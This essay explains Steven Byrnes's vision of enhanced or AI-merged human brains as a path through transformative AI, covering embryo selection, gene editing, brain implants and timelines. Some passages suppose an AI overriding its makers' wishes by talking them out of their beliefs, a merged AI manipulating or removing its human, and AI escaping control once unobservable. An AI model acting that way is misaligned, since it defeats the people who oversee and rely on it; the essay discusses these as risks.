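# Supercharged Human Brains as a Path Through Transformative AI: Steven Byrnes's Third Vision

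## What Byrnes means by supercharged human brains

"Supercharged biological human brains" is Steven Byrnes's label for one way people hope the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence might go well. The hope is that living human brains become far more capable than they are today, either because some technology raises human intelligence or because people merge with AI. The label comes from *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an essay Byrnes posted on 17 January 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. He sorts people's hopes for AI into four kinds and calls supercharged brains Vision 3.

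Transformative AI (TAI) means AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though Byrnes uses the term for something more capable, like a new intelligent species that could run the world without people. The alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI want what its makers, or humanity, would want it to want. People can switch off a weak AI that has bad aims. Byrnes argues that once AIs are too strong for that, the outcome depends entirely on whether they have good motives, and he thinks nobody has yet invented a way to give them any.

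Byrnes works on AGI safety in Boston, focusing on the brain's algorithms and what he calls brain-like AGI. The Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* page lists a physics PhD from UC Berkeley, work as a physicist in academia and industry, and a research fellowship at the Astera Institute. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says that human intelligence comes from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He worries that although nobody understands that algorithm today, someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar. He believes it is more powerful than large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, and guesses that LLMs will plateau short of AGI. He admitted at the end of 2025 that they had not plateaued yet, and they kept improving through 2026.

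Byrnes's essay surveys the futures people have in mind when they work towards a good outcome from transformative AI. He describes four, which he calls caricatures, and for each he covers the usual assumptions, the causes for concern, and the people and research programmes involved. He wrote for readers who already know the AI alignment literature and accept its common assumptions, and he warns them to expect jargon and oversimplification. He keeps asking what someone who holds a given vision should work on, which explains much of how he distinguishes the four.

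### The other three visions

Helper AIs (Vision 1) do specifically what humans want. Their supporters mostly expect transformative AI to resemble better LLMs, and Byrnes considers the helper vision the main one at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A few supporters want a permanent world of helpers, but more see helpers as a safe way to reach a different future, since people with AI assistance could make progress on alignment and set up better institutions.

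Autonomous AIs (Vision 2) act in the world on their own judgement of what is best. Byrnes likens them to humans, animals and game-playing agents such as AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II. He expects them to keep learning as they act. He also includes whole brain emulation in this category, meaning a working software copy of a particular person's brain.

In Byrnes's view, the supporters of "Don't build TAI" (Vision 4) are an uneasy coalition. Some want to delay transformative AI, generally to give researchers more time to solve alignment, while others want nobody ever to build it.

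Byrnes grants that there is no sharp line between helper AIs and autonomous ones. One commenter pointed out that a helper might work on a research project for the equivalent of many months without human contact, which sounds autonomous. Byrnes answered that he was distinguishing AIs by their goals. An AI that rents a laboratory, applies for permits and runs experiments with robots to invent a better solar cell is near the helper end of the spectrum, because its supervisors know what they want from it. But if religious fundamentalists build an AI that only thinks and chats with them, and it notices the error in their beliefs and talks them out of their faith, it is much closer to the autonomous end, because its makers never wanted that.

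### The fine print and the two stories

Byrnes uses two clarifications to define Vision 3 more precisely. One is that it must centrally involve biological neurons. People born after embryo selection count, as do people whose implants connect the cortex to a computer. A whole brain emulation doesn't count, however faithful the copy, because it runs on chips.

Byrnes distinguishes clearly between a brain and an emulation, but much less clearly between merging with an AI and other ways of using one. He does not say how much "centrally" requires. If an implant let an AI do 99 per cent of someone's thinking, neurons would still take part, but it would be odd to call them central. At the other extreme, a scientist who consults an AI on her laptop belongs with the helper AIs, and it is not obvious how fast the connection has to become before she counts as merged.

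Byrnes uses "intelligence" as shorthand for whatever contributes to intellectual progress, including creativity, insight, work ethic, experience, communication and "scout mindset", the habit of wanting to know what is true even when the answer is unwelcome. A treatment that made researchers more diligent or more willing to drop a bad idea would therefore count as increasing intelligence in this sense, even if it didn't raise their IQ scores.

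A comment Byrnes left under the essay helps explain why scout mindset is on the list. He writes that many people, "maybe including me", are wrong about important things and not very willing to find out. Such a person would not ask a helper AI for its opinion, or would ignore the opinion, or would swap the AI for a more sycophantic one. Extra brainpower alone presumably would not fix this either. The definition is so broad that, read literally, "experience" and "communication" would include good mentoring and better-run meetings, which hardly amount to supercharging a brain. Even if a technology reliably raised test scores, that would show a gain in only part of what Byrnes means.

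People tell two stories about what supercharged brains are for. In the stepping-stone story, enhanced humans either solve alignment themselves or work out which of the other three visions to pursue and how to get there. They have to think better than today's researchers, and early enough to matter, but they never have to compete with powerful AI. Byrnes's reservations are about the timing and the size of the gain. The enhanced humans might choose to build autonomous AIs with good motives, or they might conclude that nobody should build transformative AI at all.

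In the end-state story, the enhanced humans themselves become the superintelligences of the future, perhaps by merging with AI. This is far more demanding than using enhancement as a stepping stone, because brains, or brains joined to machines, would have to keep up indefinitely with any AI that runs on chips alone. Byrnes doubts that they could, and he has not seen a plausible, detailed account of merging. His view is roughly that enhancement is welcome as a stepping stone but hopeless as an end state.

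### Who holds this vision

Byrnes's examples of advocacy are the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a Wait But Why blog post on Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, and "We have to Upgrade" by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. McCaleb and the Astera Institute have funded Byrnes's research since August 2022, as Byrnes acknowledges in *My AGI safety research*. Byrnes thus has doubts about merging even though one of his own funders is enthusiastic about it.

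People differ on whether enhancement would come before or after advanced AI. Byrnes reads an old blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a plan in which helper AIs come first and lead to a merge, though he says he could be wrong. As Byrnes understands it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, hopes that more intelligent humans will come first and then work out what to do about AI. When he was writing in early 2024, MIRI had expressed enthusiasm for the idea but, as far as he knew, had done nothing more.

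Byrnes counts work on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) as generally relevant, and names Neuralink, Forest Neurotech and Kernel as organisations in the field. These devices read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. He also lists embryo selection, gene therapy in adults and "arguably nootropics", drugs that people take in the hope of thinking better. He says he does not know the details of these genetic and drug routes, so at least in this essay, he does not base his guesses about how soon enhanced people might arrive or how capable they would be on a study of the genetics. He also includes parts of neuroscience, psychology and connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to one another, on the theory that a brain is easier to improve or interface with if one understands how it works.

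### Why the line runs at biological neurons

One commenter disagreed with Byrnes's definition of Vision 3, arguing that it should cover an AGI so brain-like that it is in effect an accurate emulation, whether or not it uses neurons. The commenter thought one could then trust such an AGI as much as one can trust a human, though not necessarily very much.

Byrnes replied that the commenter was asking why one should trust an AI, whereas he was asking what to work on or fund. For his question, he argued, it matters a great deal in practice whether the mind runs on neurons. Very ambitious BCI research is critical for merging but only slightly relevant to emulation, and the reverse is true of measuring the connections in human brains. Testing a mind inside a secure simulated environment is useful only for emulations. He added that one could speed up an emulation 100-fold, duplicate it and tweak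 it, which is basically impossible with living tissue.

This holds up as an answer about funding. A donor who wants emulations should fund brain mapping, and one who wants merging should fund interfaces, so a single label for both would help neither donor. But if categories are meant to guide what people work on, Byrnes's Vision 3 is also too broad. Embryo selection requires no electrodes, and gene therapy and implant engineering have little in common except that patients keep their neurons.

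If the question is whom to trust, most of the reply is irrelevant, because what matters is where a mind gets its motives. Byrnes largely agrees with his critic about where those motives come from. He argues in the essay that if humans can make decisions we are happy about, emulations of those humans can in principle make the same decisions. When another commenter claimed that love, caring and family belong to the biological body, he answered that lifelong quadriplegics can love perfectly well, and that a perfect emulation of his own brain would share his values. By that reasoning, an emulation of a decent person belongs in the same category as an enhanced decent person, but Byrnes's scheme groups it with AIs whose motives may be nothing like ours.

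Byrnes's remark about speed and copying does bear on trust, though, and he could have developed it further. The commenter who cared about biology also argued that a software copy that does not easily die has less need of other people's care, so its concerns would start to change at once, whatever they were at first. Byrnes has since written in *My AGI safety research* that his biggest concern about giving AGIs human-like drives is a related one: human social instincts may work as we would like only in an agent that runs at human speed, inside a human society, with some balance of power.

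Byrnes argues both sides of this question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). His inner pessimist holds that people stay honest partly because someone might catch them lying, and that a mind too capable to be caught would lose this restraint. His inner optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues for their own sake, and cites Lee Kuan Yew as an example of someone who had plenty of power for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed sane and humble. Byrnes is writing about artificial minds, but the same doubt would apply to a person running at a hundred times normal speed in thousands of copies.

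So neurons are a poor proxy for limits on power, though even a rough proxy gives some reason to draw the line there when the question is trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulations would run at no more than about five times real time and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour each. An emulation that slow and expensive would be much closer to an unusually quick colleague than to the being Byrnes describes. Meanwhile, a person who had merged with a powerful AI would keep every neuron and lose the human limits. On trust, the commenter has the stronger argument for any faithful emulation that stays near human speed and human numbers.

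### Where Byrnes himself stands

In discussing Vision 3, Byrnes reports a hope held mainly by other people. His own work falls under Vision 2. He is trying to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human compassion, friendship and the like, so that whoever builds a brain-like AGI has a starting point for giving it good motives. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* distinguishes trying to bring a vision about from planning for the possibility that it happens, and Byrnes has mixed feelings about trying to bring about the autonomous AIs of Vision 2. He really dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species that most people do not want, but he thinks it will probably happen anyway, perhaps with little notice.

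Byrnes doesn't object to people who would rather leave the problem to the enhanced humans of Vision 3, as long as others work on it directly in the meantime. By 2026 he was planning his research for a future in which enhancement may have failed. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes that someone already has a brain-like AGI and that the attempt to pause AI has failed. If the fallback was human intelligence amplification, brain-computer interfaces or whole brain emulation, he writes, that has failed too, "and now we're onto Plan C or D or whatever".

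## Enhanced humans as a stepping stone

For enhanced humans to serve as a stepping stone, five things must happen. Someone must find a method that raises intelligence, and enough people must receive it. Some of them must become capable researchers and work on the problem of powerful AI. They must solve alignment or find a better plan, and they must do so before dangerous AI arrives. If each step had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about one in six.

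In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes calls this story unobjectionable as far as it goes, provided that direct work on AI continues in parallel. Enhanced people would have less time to work on the problem than researchers who start now. He has two reservations, that enhanced people may come too late and that they may be only modestly more competent than people today. These are connected, because the one genetic method clinics can already use gives a small gain, and the methods that might give a large one don't exist yet.

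### What embryo selection adds

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain is roughly the expected best of n random draws, multiplied by how widely the predicted trait varies among siblings. Suppose a couple has 10 embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variance has a correlation of 0.316 with IQ, the square root of 0.10. Siblings also resemble each other genetically, so their scores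 vary less than strangers' scores do, by a factor of the square root of two:

1.54 × 15 × 0.316 / 1.414 ≈ 5 IQ points

The 10 per cent figure is about right. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who gave up research on AI alignment to work on human intelligence amplification, cites a published score that explains just over 12 per cent of the variance. Using that score would raise the estimate to nearly 6 points. Extra embryos help surprisingly little, since using 100 instead of 10 would bring the gain to about 8 points. A score that explained 40 per cent of the variance would help more, doubling the original estimate to 10 points.

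Real couples would gain less. Many have fewer than 10 usable embryos, and the top-scoring one may fail to implant. Scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect family background, which siblings share. If the correlation within families were half as strong, the 5 points would shrink to about 2.5. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants.

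For any one child, even Byrnes's "modestly" overstates the gain, because a few points is small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings. The gain matters more across a large group, because a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. If IQ still follows a bell curve that far out, a 5-point shift would raise the number of children with an IQ above 160 from about 3 in 100,000 to about 12. A few more such people could matter to a field as small as alignment research, but only if embryo selection became common and some of them went into the field.

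### Larger changes to the genome

Benson-Tilsen has the much bigger goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level that one person in a trillion would reach if ability followed a bell curve. His overview compares the possible methods in a table, but he stresses that it contains "made-up numbers", so it is only a guide to his opinions. He dismisses nootropics, brain training and better sleep as "weaksauce", meaning that they might help a little but will not produce extraordinary thinkers.

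His preferred route is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. One way to get such a genome is to edit many variants in a stem cell. Another is iterated meiotic selection, in which a laboratory would repeatedly put cells through the genetic reshuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best result each time, without anyone having to be born between rounds.

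The gain in IQ is calculated the same way as for embryo selection, but the increase in the score is much larger. Choosing the best of 10 embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations (1.54 divided by 1.414). Benson-Tilsen calculates that iterated meiotic selection could raise it by more than 10. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, each standard deviation of score is worth about a third of a standard deviation of IQ, so he estimates a gain of about 50 points.

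A gain of fifty points would be large, but still less than half of what he is aiming for. A child of average parents would reach about 150, a little over three standard deviations above the mean. Reaching seven standard deviations would take exceptional parents, much better scores, or both.

The 50-point figure also depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from people who carry ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody has ever had a score 10 standard deviations from the mean. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's later work called it a grave error to assume that the effects keep adding up without side effects, and said that measuring the side effects takes decades. Benson-Tilsen himself expects enhancement to level off for safety reasons, because pushing any trait too far, such as brain size or metabolism, eventually damages health.

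The same doubt has an evolutionary version. If evolution could have made a change to the brain that raised intelligence without drawbacks, it should already have done so. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and thinks there are ways around it. For example, a brain that needs more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce but hardly matters now, and selection in a laboratory can be much stronger than natural selection was.

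Benson-Tilsen considers the main practical obstacle to be giving edited stem cells the chemical marks that eggs and sperm carry on their DNA. These marks help determine which genes become active as the embryo develops. Stem cells edited in a dish have the wrong marks, and biologists don't fully understand which ones healthy development needs or how to restore them.

Clinics can screen embryos with polygenic scores, but they cannot yet use iterated meiotic selection, chromosome selection or repeated rounds of editing. The first babies known to come from edited embryos, born in China in 2018, had edits aimed at a single gene, whereas a large change in IQ would require editing many genes.

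### Why adult brains are harder

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up and let people decide for themselves whether to be enhanced. One proposal is to edit IQ-raising variants directly into the brain cells of living people. Germline editing has to change only one cell, but an adult brain has tens of billions of neurons, behind a skull and a barrier that keeps out most large molecules. Many cells would never receive the edits, and the editing tools damage DNA in some of the cells they reach.

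Even perfect delivery would recover only part of the effect. Many of the relevant genes act only while the brain is forming. By adulthood, the brain has also pruned many of its long-range connections and lost much of its early flexibility. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. If anyone got near that ceiling, adult editing would be the better stepping stone, because a working alignment researcher could use 30 extra points almost at once.

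He doubts that adult enhancement will come quickly, though, as he explains in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026). (Reprogenetics is his term for technologies that let parents influence their future children's genomes.) Germline methods can draw on data from very large numbers of living people, whereas an experimenter who treats one adult volunteer and waits a year has a single data point. Practice also raises scores on intelligence tests, which makes it hard to test the same person repeatedly. Animal studies can help check whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes humans cleverer. He concludes that adult methods could take decades too, unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His argument is reasonable for the average project, but a lucky discovery in adults would bring benefits immediately, unlike any discovery about embryos.

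### Whether they would arrive in time

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) raised the timing objection that an enhanced person born today will not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, which is too late to help if AGI arrives within 15. Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics is almost totally useless in that case, as he writes in the FAQ.

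Byrnes replies that nobody should be very confident AGI will come so soon, and that speeding up the technology is valuable if it doesn't. He imagines that enhanced people would eventually make the world safe from AGI, and that extra effort today could let them do so in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is then the probability that AGI would have arrived between those two dates. He calculates this for a 5 per cent chance of AGI each year and for a 10 per cent chance, which he regards as extremely aggressive. The table also includes the date when a child born now turns 22.

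| Chance of AGI in each year | No AGI after 22 years | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 lowers the total risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year, it lowers the total risk by about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen is right that even one point would be worth a great deal of money if human survival is at stake.

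If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, then even with the faster programme there is an 87 per cent chance that it arrives before the enhanced people have finished. The calculation also assumes that they will succeed if they have enough time. If their chance of success were 30 per cent, the gain would fall from 5 percentage points to 1.5. Benson-Tilsen has therefore made a good case for spending more on enhancement at the margin, which is compatible with Byrnes's view that nobody should rely on it. Benson-Tilsen himself ranks a pause in AI development above enhancement.

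Children conceived now through embryo selection would have better odds of growing up in time, about one in three or one in ten, but they would gain only a few points. Larger gains require a technology that nobody has finished developing, and the children born using it would then need another two decades to grow up.

### What AI can already do

Benson-Tilsen's reply depends heavily on how far away AGI is. He argues that current AIs are skilled mainly where they have plenty of human work to copy, and that humans remain well ahead at forming new concepts. Byrnes holds a similar view of language models. In early 2026 he dropped his prediction that they would plateau, since they plainly keep improving, just as chess programs do. He still thinks they will never match the full range of human ability, and that a different kind of AI will.

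Byrnes explains why in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, but they stay fixed while people use the model. Byrnes imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts it could not build on the ideas in them. Each time the model produces a word, it has to interpret the unfamiliar text afresh, in a limited number of steps. A human student would spend weeks on the same books, and her brain would change as she learned.

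Nobody has run this experiment. One critic replied that a model can write explanations for itself as it goes, and that further training could teach it to write ones it can absorb quickly. The critic added that a model might automate most AI research without mastering any subject as new to it as linear algebra would be in the experiment. The second point matters more here, because an AI could become dangerous well before it matched humans at everything. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes still argued that the models get most of their abilities from copying human text and far less from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

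A proof from autumn 2026 makes this position harder to hold. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved even if companies spent billions on it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The evening before Aaronson heard the news, someone at dinner had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away.

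Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covers two AI proofs that followed, both of the VP versus VNP conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of algebraic computation. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a series of results in combinatorics and proposals in fundamental physics, all within 10 days, but notes that human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

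None of this directly refutes Byrnes, because the models had been trained on a vast amount of number theory and so were not in the position of his imagined student. But the results show how far an AI can go with concepts that people have already written down, and they weaken any argument that assumes hard intellectual problems will stay unsolved until humans are enhanced. Work that no computer can check may still stay unsolved until then, and if enhanced people have a special contribution to make, it is probably there. For example, no tool can verify that a plan for aligning a superintelligence is sound in the way that Lean can verify a proof about prime numbers.

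Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, but the wait for it gives human enhancement less time than one might think. In June 2025 he guessed that it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, while stressing that nobody knows. A child conceived in December 2026 would be about 22 at the end of that range. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself put AGI far off, because the delay depends on how new the paradigm has to be. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and chatbots followed about five years later.

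### Whether enhanced people would keep humane values

The main reason to enhance humans rather than build minds from scratch is that enhanced humans are more likely to have good values. An enhanced child would still have a human brain, with the usual drives towards affection, play and friendship, and would grow up among other people. Byrnes says he trusts the next generation of humans without knowing what world they will choose to create, and it would be odd to stop trusting them because they had a few more IQ points.

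Benson-Tilsen worries about value drift, in which a human-like mind ends up with distorted or alien values, mostly in whole brain emulations. The deeper parts of the brain, which have a lot to do with what people care about, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the software run. He considers the danger much lower for methods that modify a working human brain.

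That reassurance is strongest for small changes. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on an IQ score would differ from its parents' genomes in a great many places, and the score doesn't measure how those changes affect temperament. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents could also select for mental health and sanity. But he admits that wisdom and philosophical insight are probably even harder to increase than intelligence. He hopes that if enough people are enhanced, some will have those qualities by chance.

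Kind people can also make things worse. Many gifted and well-meaning researchers now work on making AI more capable, and some enhanced people would presumably join them. Benson-Tilsen accepts that intelligence amplification might increase the risk from AGI, but he leaves the reasons out of the FAQ. This risk is a weak point in the stepping-stone argument, which depends on enhanced people being both quicker than today's experts and wiser about AI.

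### Who pays for it

Money for the field is scarce. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this by asking whether his readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on speeding up intelligence amplification. He blames the shortage partly on donors' belief that AGI is coming too soon for enhancement to matter. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term future, has a themed grant round for human enhancement, and the Berkeley Genomics Project, which works on reprogenetics, was looking for staff and collaborators in 2026.

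Parents may end up paying for more of the development of reprogenetics than philanthropists do. Almost the same technology can lower a child's risk of disease or raise intelligence, and far more people want the former. Millions of babies have been born through IVF, so clinics already have customers who could add genetic selection to the procedure. Political opposition could still hinder it. One critic compared reprogenetics to the eugenics of the past, which also promised too much and played to people's prejudices. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenicists wanted an authority to decide which traits were good, whereas he wants to leave the choice to parents and set norms against pressuring them.

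Adult enhancement has no market of that size, since brain implants and cell transplants serve relatively small groups of patients. Benson-Tilsen writes that he would probably drop reprogenetics and join a Manhattan Project for adult enhancement if one existed.

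## Enhanced or merged humans as the final superintelligences

In the end-state story, enhanced people have to remain the most capable minds on Earth after somebody builds powerful AI. Its supporters therefore talk more about implants than genes, because an implant could in principle connect a brain to a computer, while genetic changes can only improve the brain itself.

Ray Kurzweil has argued for decades that humans will become superintelligent by merging with machines. He predicts in his books that tiny devices will connect the human cortex to cloud computers during the 2030s, multiplying human intelligence enormously by 2045.

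Tim Urban's essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017) describes how Elon Musk expects a merged mind to feel. The brain already has an older limbic system, which produces hunger and fear, and a cortex that does most of the planning. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Musk thinks an AI layer would seem just as much a part of oneself, so that when the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that she had solved it. Urban admits that for a long time he could only picture the AI layer as a voice in his head. He also argues that people with phones are already cyborgs, because he thinks what matters is what a person can do, whether the work happens inside or outside the skull.

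In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argues that humans and AIs should become one team, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight. If they don't merge, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thought the merge had already begun, and that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Many people have since become close friends with chatbots without becoming superintelligent. Altman's tone has also changed. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. But he and OpenAI have also backed Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that launched with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New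 Take On Fusing Humans*.

### McCaleb's two timelines

Jed McCaleb explains his reasoning more explicitly than the others. In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), he argues that AGI seems inevitable and that present-day humans will lose control soon after it arrives. He doubts that anyone could keep an AGI aligned for long, since it would be far smarter than its makers and would keep changing. He also thinks that even if he is wrong about control or alignment, people are not wise enough for such power, because awful people would have it too. He concludes that the outcome can be good for humans only if they become superintelligent themselves.

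Those premises don't show that enhanced humans would do well, only that unenhanced ones would do badly. The doubt about alignment also applies to the plan. If nobody can keep a much smarter, changing machine aligned with human values, it is unclear why the machine half of a merged person would stay aligned with the human half. An implant that raised only intelligence would also make awful people more dangerous. McCaleb recognizes this last problem and wants technology that treats trauma and reduces fear as well.

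McCaleb's plan also depends on timing. In 2023 he guessed that AGI was three or four years away and that humans would lose control two or three years after that, or around 2029. He estimated, with very large error bars, that people could upgrade in about 15 years, or around 2038. He says the plan fails on the current trajectory. For it to work, people would have to speed up brain research or delay the loss of control.

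Byrnes hopes that more money, researchers and prestige would shorten the 15 years, and that AI would help with the science. He most needs help from an AGI that stays aligned long enough to do the research, so that part of the plan relies on the alignment he expects to fail.

Several commenters thought 15 years was too optimistic. One had started a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, and left after concluding that substantial gains were 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic medicine funds cures and resists attempts to improve on normal health. This commenter thought delaying AI would be easier than speeding up the biology. Another put the chance of an upgrade in about 15 years at essentially zero, arguing that even if a prototype already worked in chimpanzees, adapting it for humans and getting it through ethical review and trials would probably take that long.

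### Slow neurons and limited space

Byrnes guesses in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* that if the upgrade did arrive in time, even the best possible enhanced brain would come nowhere near the best possible AI on silicon chips, because its neurons would still be slow and limited in number. The 100-fold speed-up he imagines for an emulation gives an idea of the difference.

In the month an enhanced human spends on a problem, a competing mind running at 100 times human speed could do a little over eight years of thinking, about the time a person needs to earn a degree and a doctorate.

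The figure of 100 is an assumption, and it may be too high for emulations. At the earlier estimate of at most five times real time, an emulation would do up to five months of thinking in a month, and a very clever human might keep up with that. But an AI designed for chips does not have to imitate every cell of a brain. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya puts the limit for neural circuits at one to two hundred cycles a second, because of how cells build up and combine electrical signals. Chips run at billions of cycles a second, around ten million times as many, though this ratio greatly overstates the difference in thinking speed because a brain does a vast amount in parallel on each cycle. Still, chips have room to get faster at thinking, and nobody knows how to make neurons run at even ten times their normal rate.

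Size is harder to compare than speed because nobody knows how much computing power a human-level mind needs, but power consumption gives a rough idea. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If its chips needed 10,000 times as much power as neurons to do the same thinking, the data centre could still do the work of 5,000 brains, and its owner could build a second one. A brain, by contrast, has to fit inside a head, and genetic enlargement soon runs into the health limits that Benson-Tilsen expects.

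Copying adds to the advantage. A thousand copies of a mind running at 100 times human speed would do more than 8,000 years of thinking in a month. They would achieve less than one mind thinking for 8,000 years, because some work has to happen in order. But the copies would all start with the same training, while each enhanced human needs about 20 years to grow up and learn a profession.

An advocate might reply that Byrnes is comparing ultimate limits, and that humans only need to stay ahead for now. The page *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers with an analogy. A cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody will build one before there are racing cars, even with a 20-year head start. The analogy doesn't prove that brains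 are like horses, but it correctly distinguishes whether something is possible from whether it will come first. The page still endorses enhancement as a stepping stone.

These comparisons are a strong argument against brains made only of neurons, but a weaker one against merging, which appeals to people because the machine half would have the speed and size of silicon.

### What merging could mean

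Byrnes's other objection is that merging "sounds great, but only if you don't think about it too hard". He has seen no plausible way to fill in the details, though he allows that he may have failed to understand one. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav had the same difficulty after searching the internet and asking on two forums. The most thorough case niplav found, Urban's essay, left unclear how merging would work.

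On the least demanding interpretation, merging means faster input and output. The person and the AI would still each do their own thinking, and the person would contribute the same things as someone with a laptop. niplav points out that someone with a keyboard can probably already carry out every operation that someone with an implant could. If an implant made people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable.

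Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, made a related point in reply to McCaleb. His *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) argues that the bottleneck is how fast humans think, not how fast they communicate. A helpful AGI would already understand speech. If someone takes a minute to reach a decision and ten seconds to say it aloud, a perfect implant would only cut the total from 70 seconds to 60.

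Input has a similar problem, because screens already deliver text quickly and the visual system absorbs it well. To improve on reading, an implant would have to deliver understanding that fits its owner's existing beliefs and skills. The If Anyone Builds It page notes that scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores thoughts and beliefs, and that partial knowledge might help AI researchers before it helped anyone with an implant.

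A more ambitious kind of merging would add memory or processing power to the brain. niplav imagines people holding about 11 items in mind instead of about 7, remembering things more reliably, and sending each other whole mental models instead of explaining them. This version fits the phrase "supercharged human brain" best, because the biological brain would still do most of the reasoning, but it also needs the most neuroscience. mdserruya observes that bonobos have much the same eyes, ears and hands as humans, and so take in and output information at about the same rate. Their brains are organised differently, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". On this view, useful extra capacity would have to come from new circuits that develop alongside the brain over time. Shulman likewise expects large gains to be difficult in brains that have finished developing.

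Even if the extra circuits worked, the neurons would limit the speed of the combined system. If a line of thought were a series of steps and a machine did half of them instantly, the whole thing would run twice as fast. If the machine did 90 per cent, the speed-up would be tenfold. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. For the combined system to match a mind that runs 100 times faster than a human, the neurons could do no more than one step in a hundred.

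At that point the AI is doing nearly all the thinking, and the person mainly contributes goals. McCaleb suggests that humans could become something like "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that helps produce fear and other emotions. The idea has some appeal because the cortex is much better at planning than the older parts of the brain, yet its plans serve their drives for food and company. In Byrnes's own theory of the brain, innate drives similarly provide the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns what to pursue.

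But evolution built the cortex and the older structures together, and engineers would have to create the same relationship between a brain and an AI. They could train the AI on the person's brain signals that indicate how much she likes each outcome. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate values separate from its plans and habits in a form an AI could use. If the AI's goals ended up different from the person's, it would have a reason to remove or manipulate her, and the implant would make that easier. Shulman would not let an AI he distrusted read from and write to human brains. So this kind of merger is safe only if someone has already solved the alignment problem.

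Shulman also argues that a merged human would soon become essentially an AI system, because AI research would keep improving the machine while the brain stayed much the same. He thinks the available enhancements would let people keep up for no more than a few weeks or months. If, for illustration, the brain and the machine contribute equally at first and the machine's contribution doubles every month, the brain supplies 1 part in 65 after six months. A slower rate would give the same result later.

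Shulman is more hopeful about emulation, because engineers could gradually improve an emulated person into an enormous superintelligence that had started out human. This may be the most credible way for humans to become the final superintelligences, but it falls outside Vision 3 because it doesn't use living neurons.

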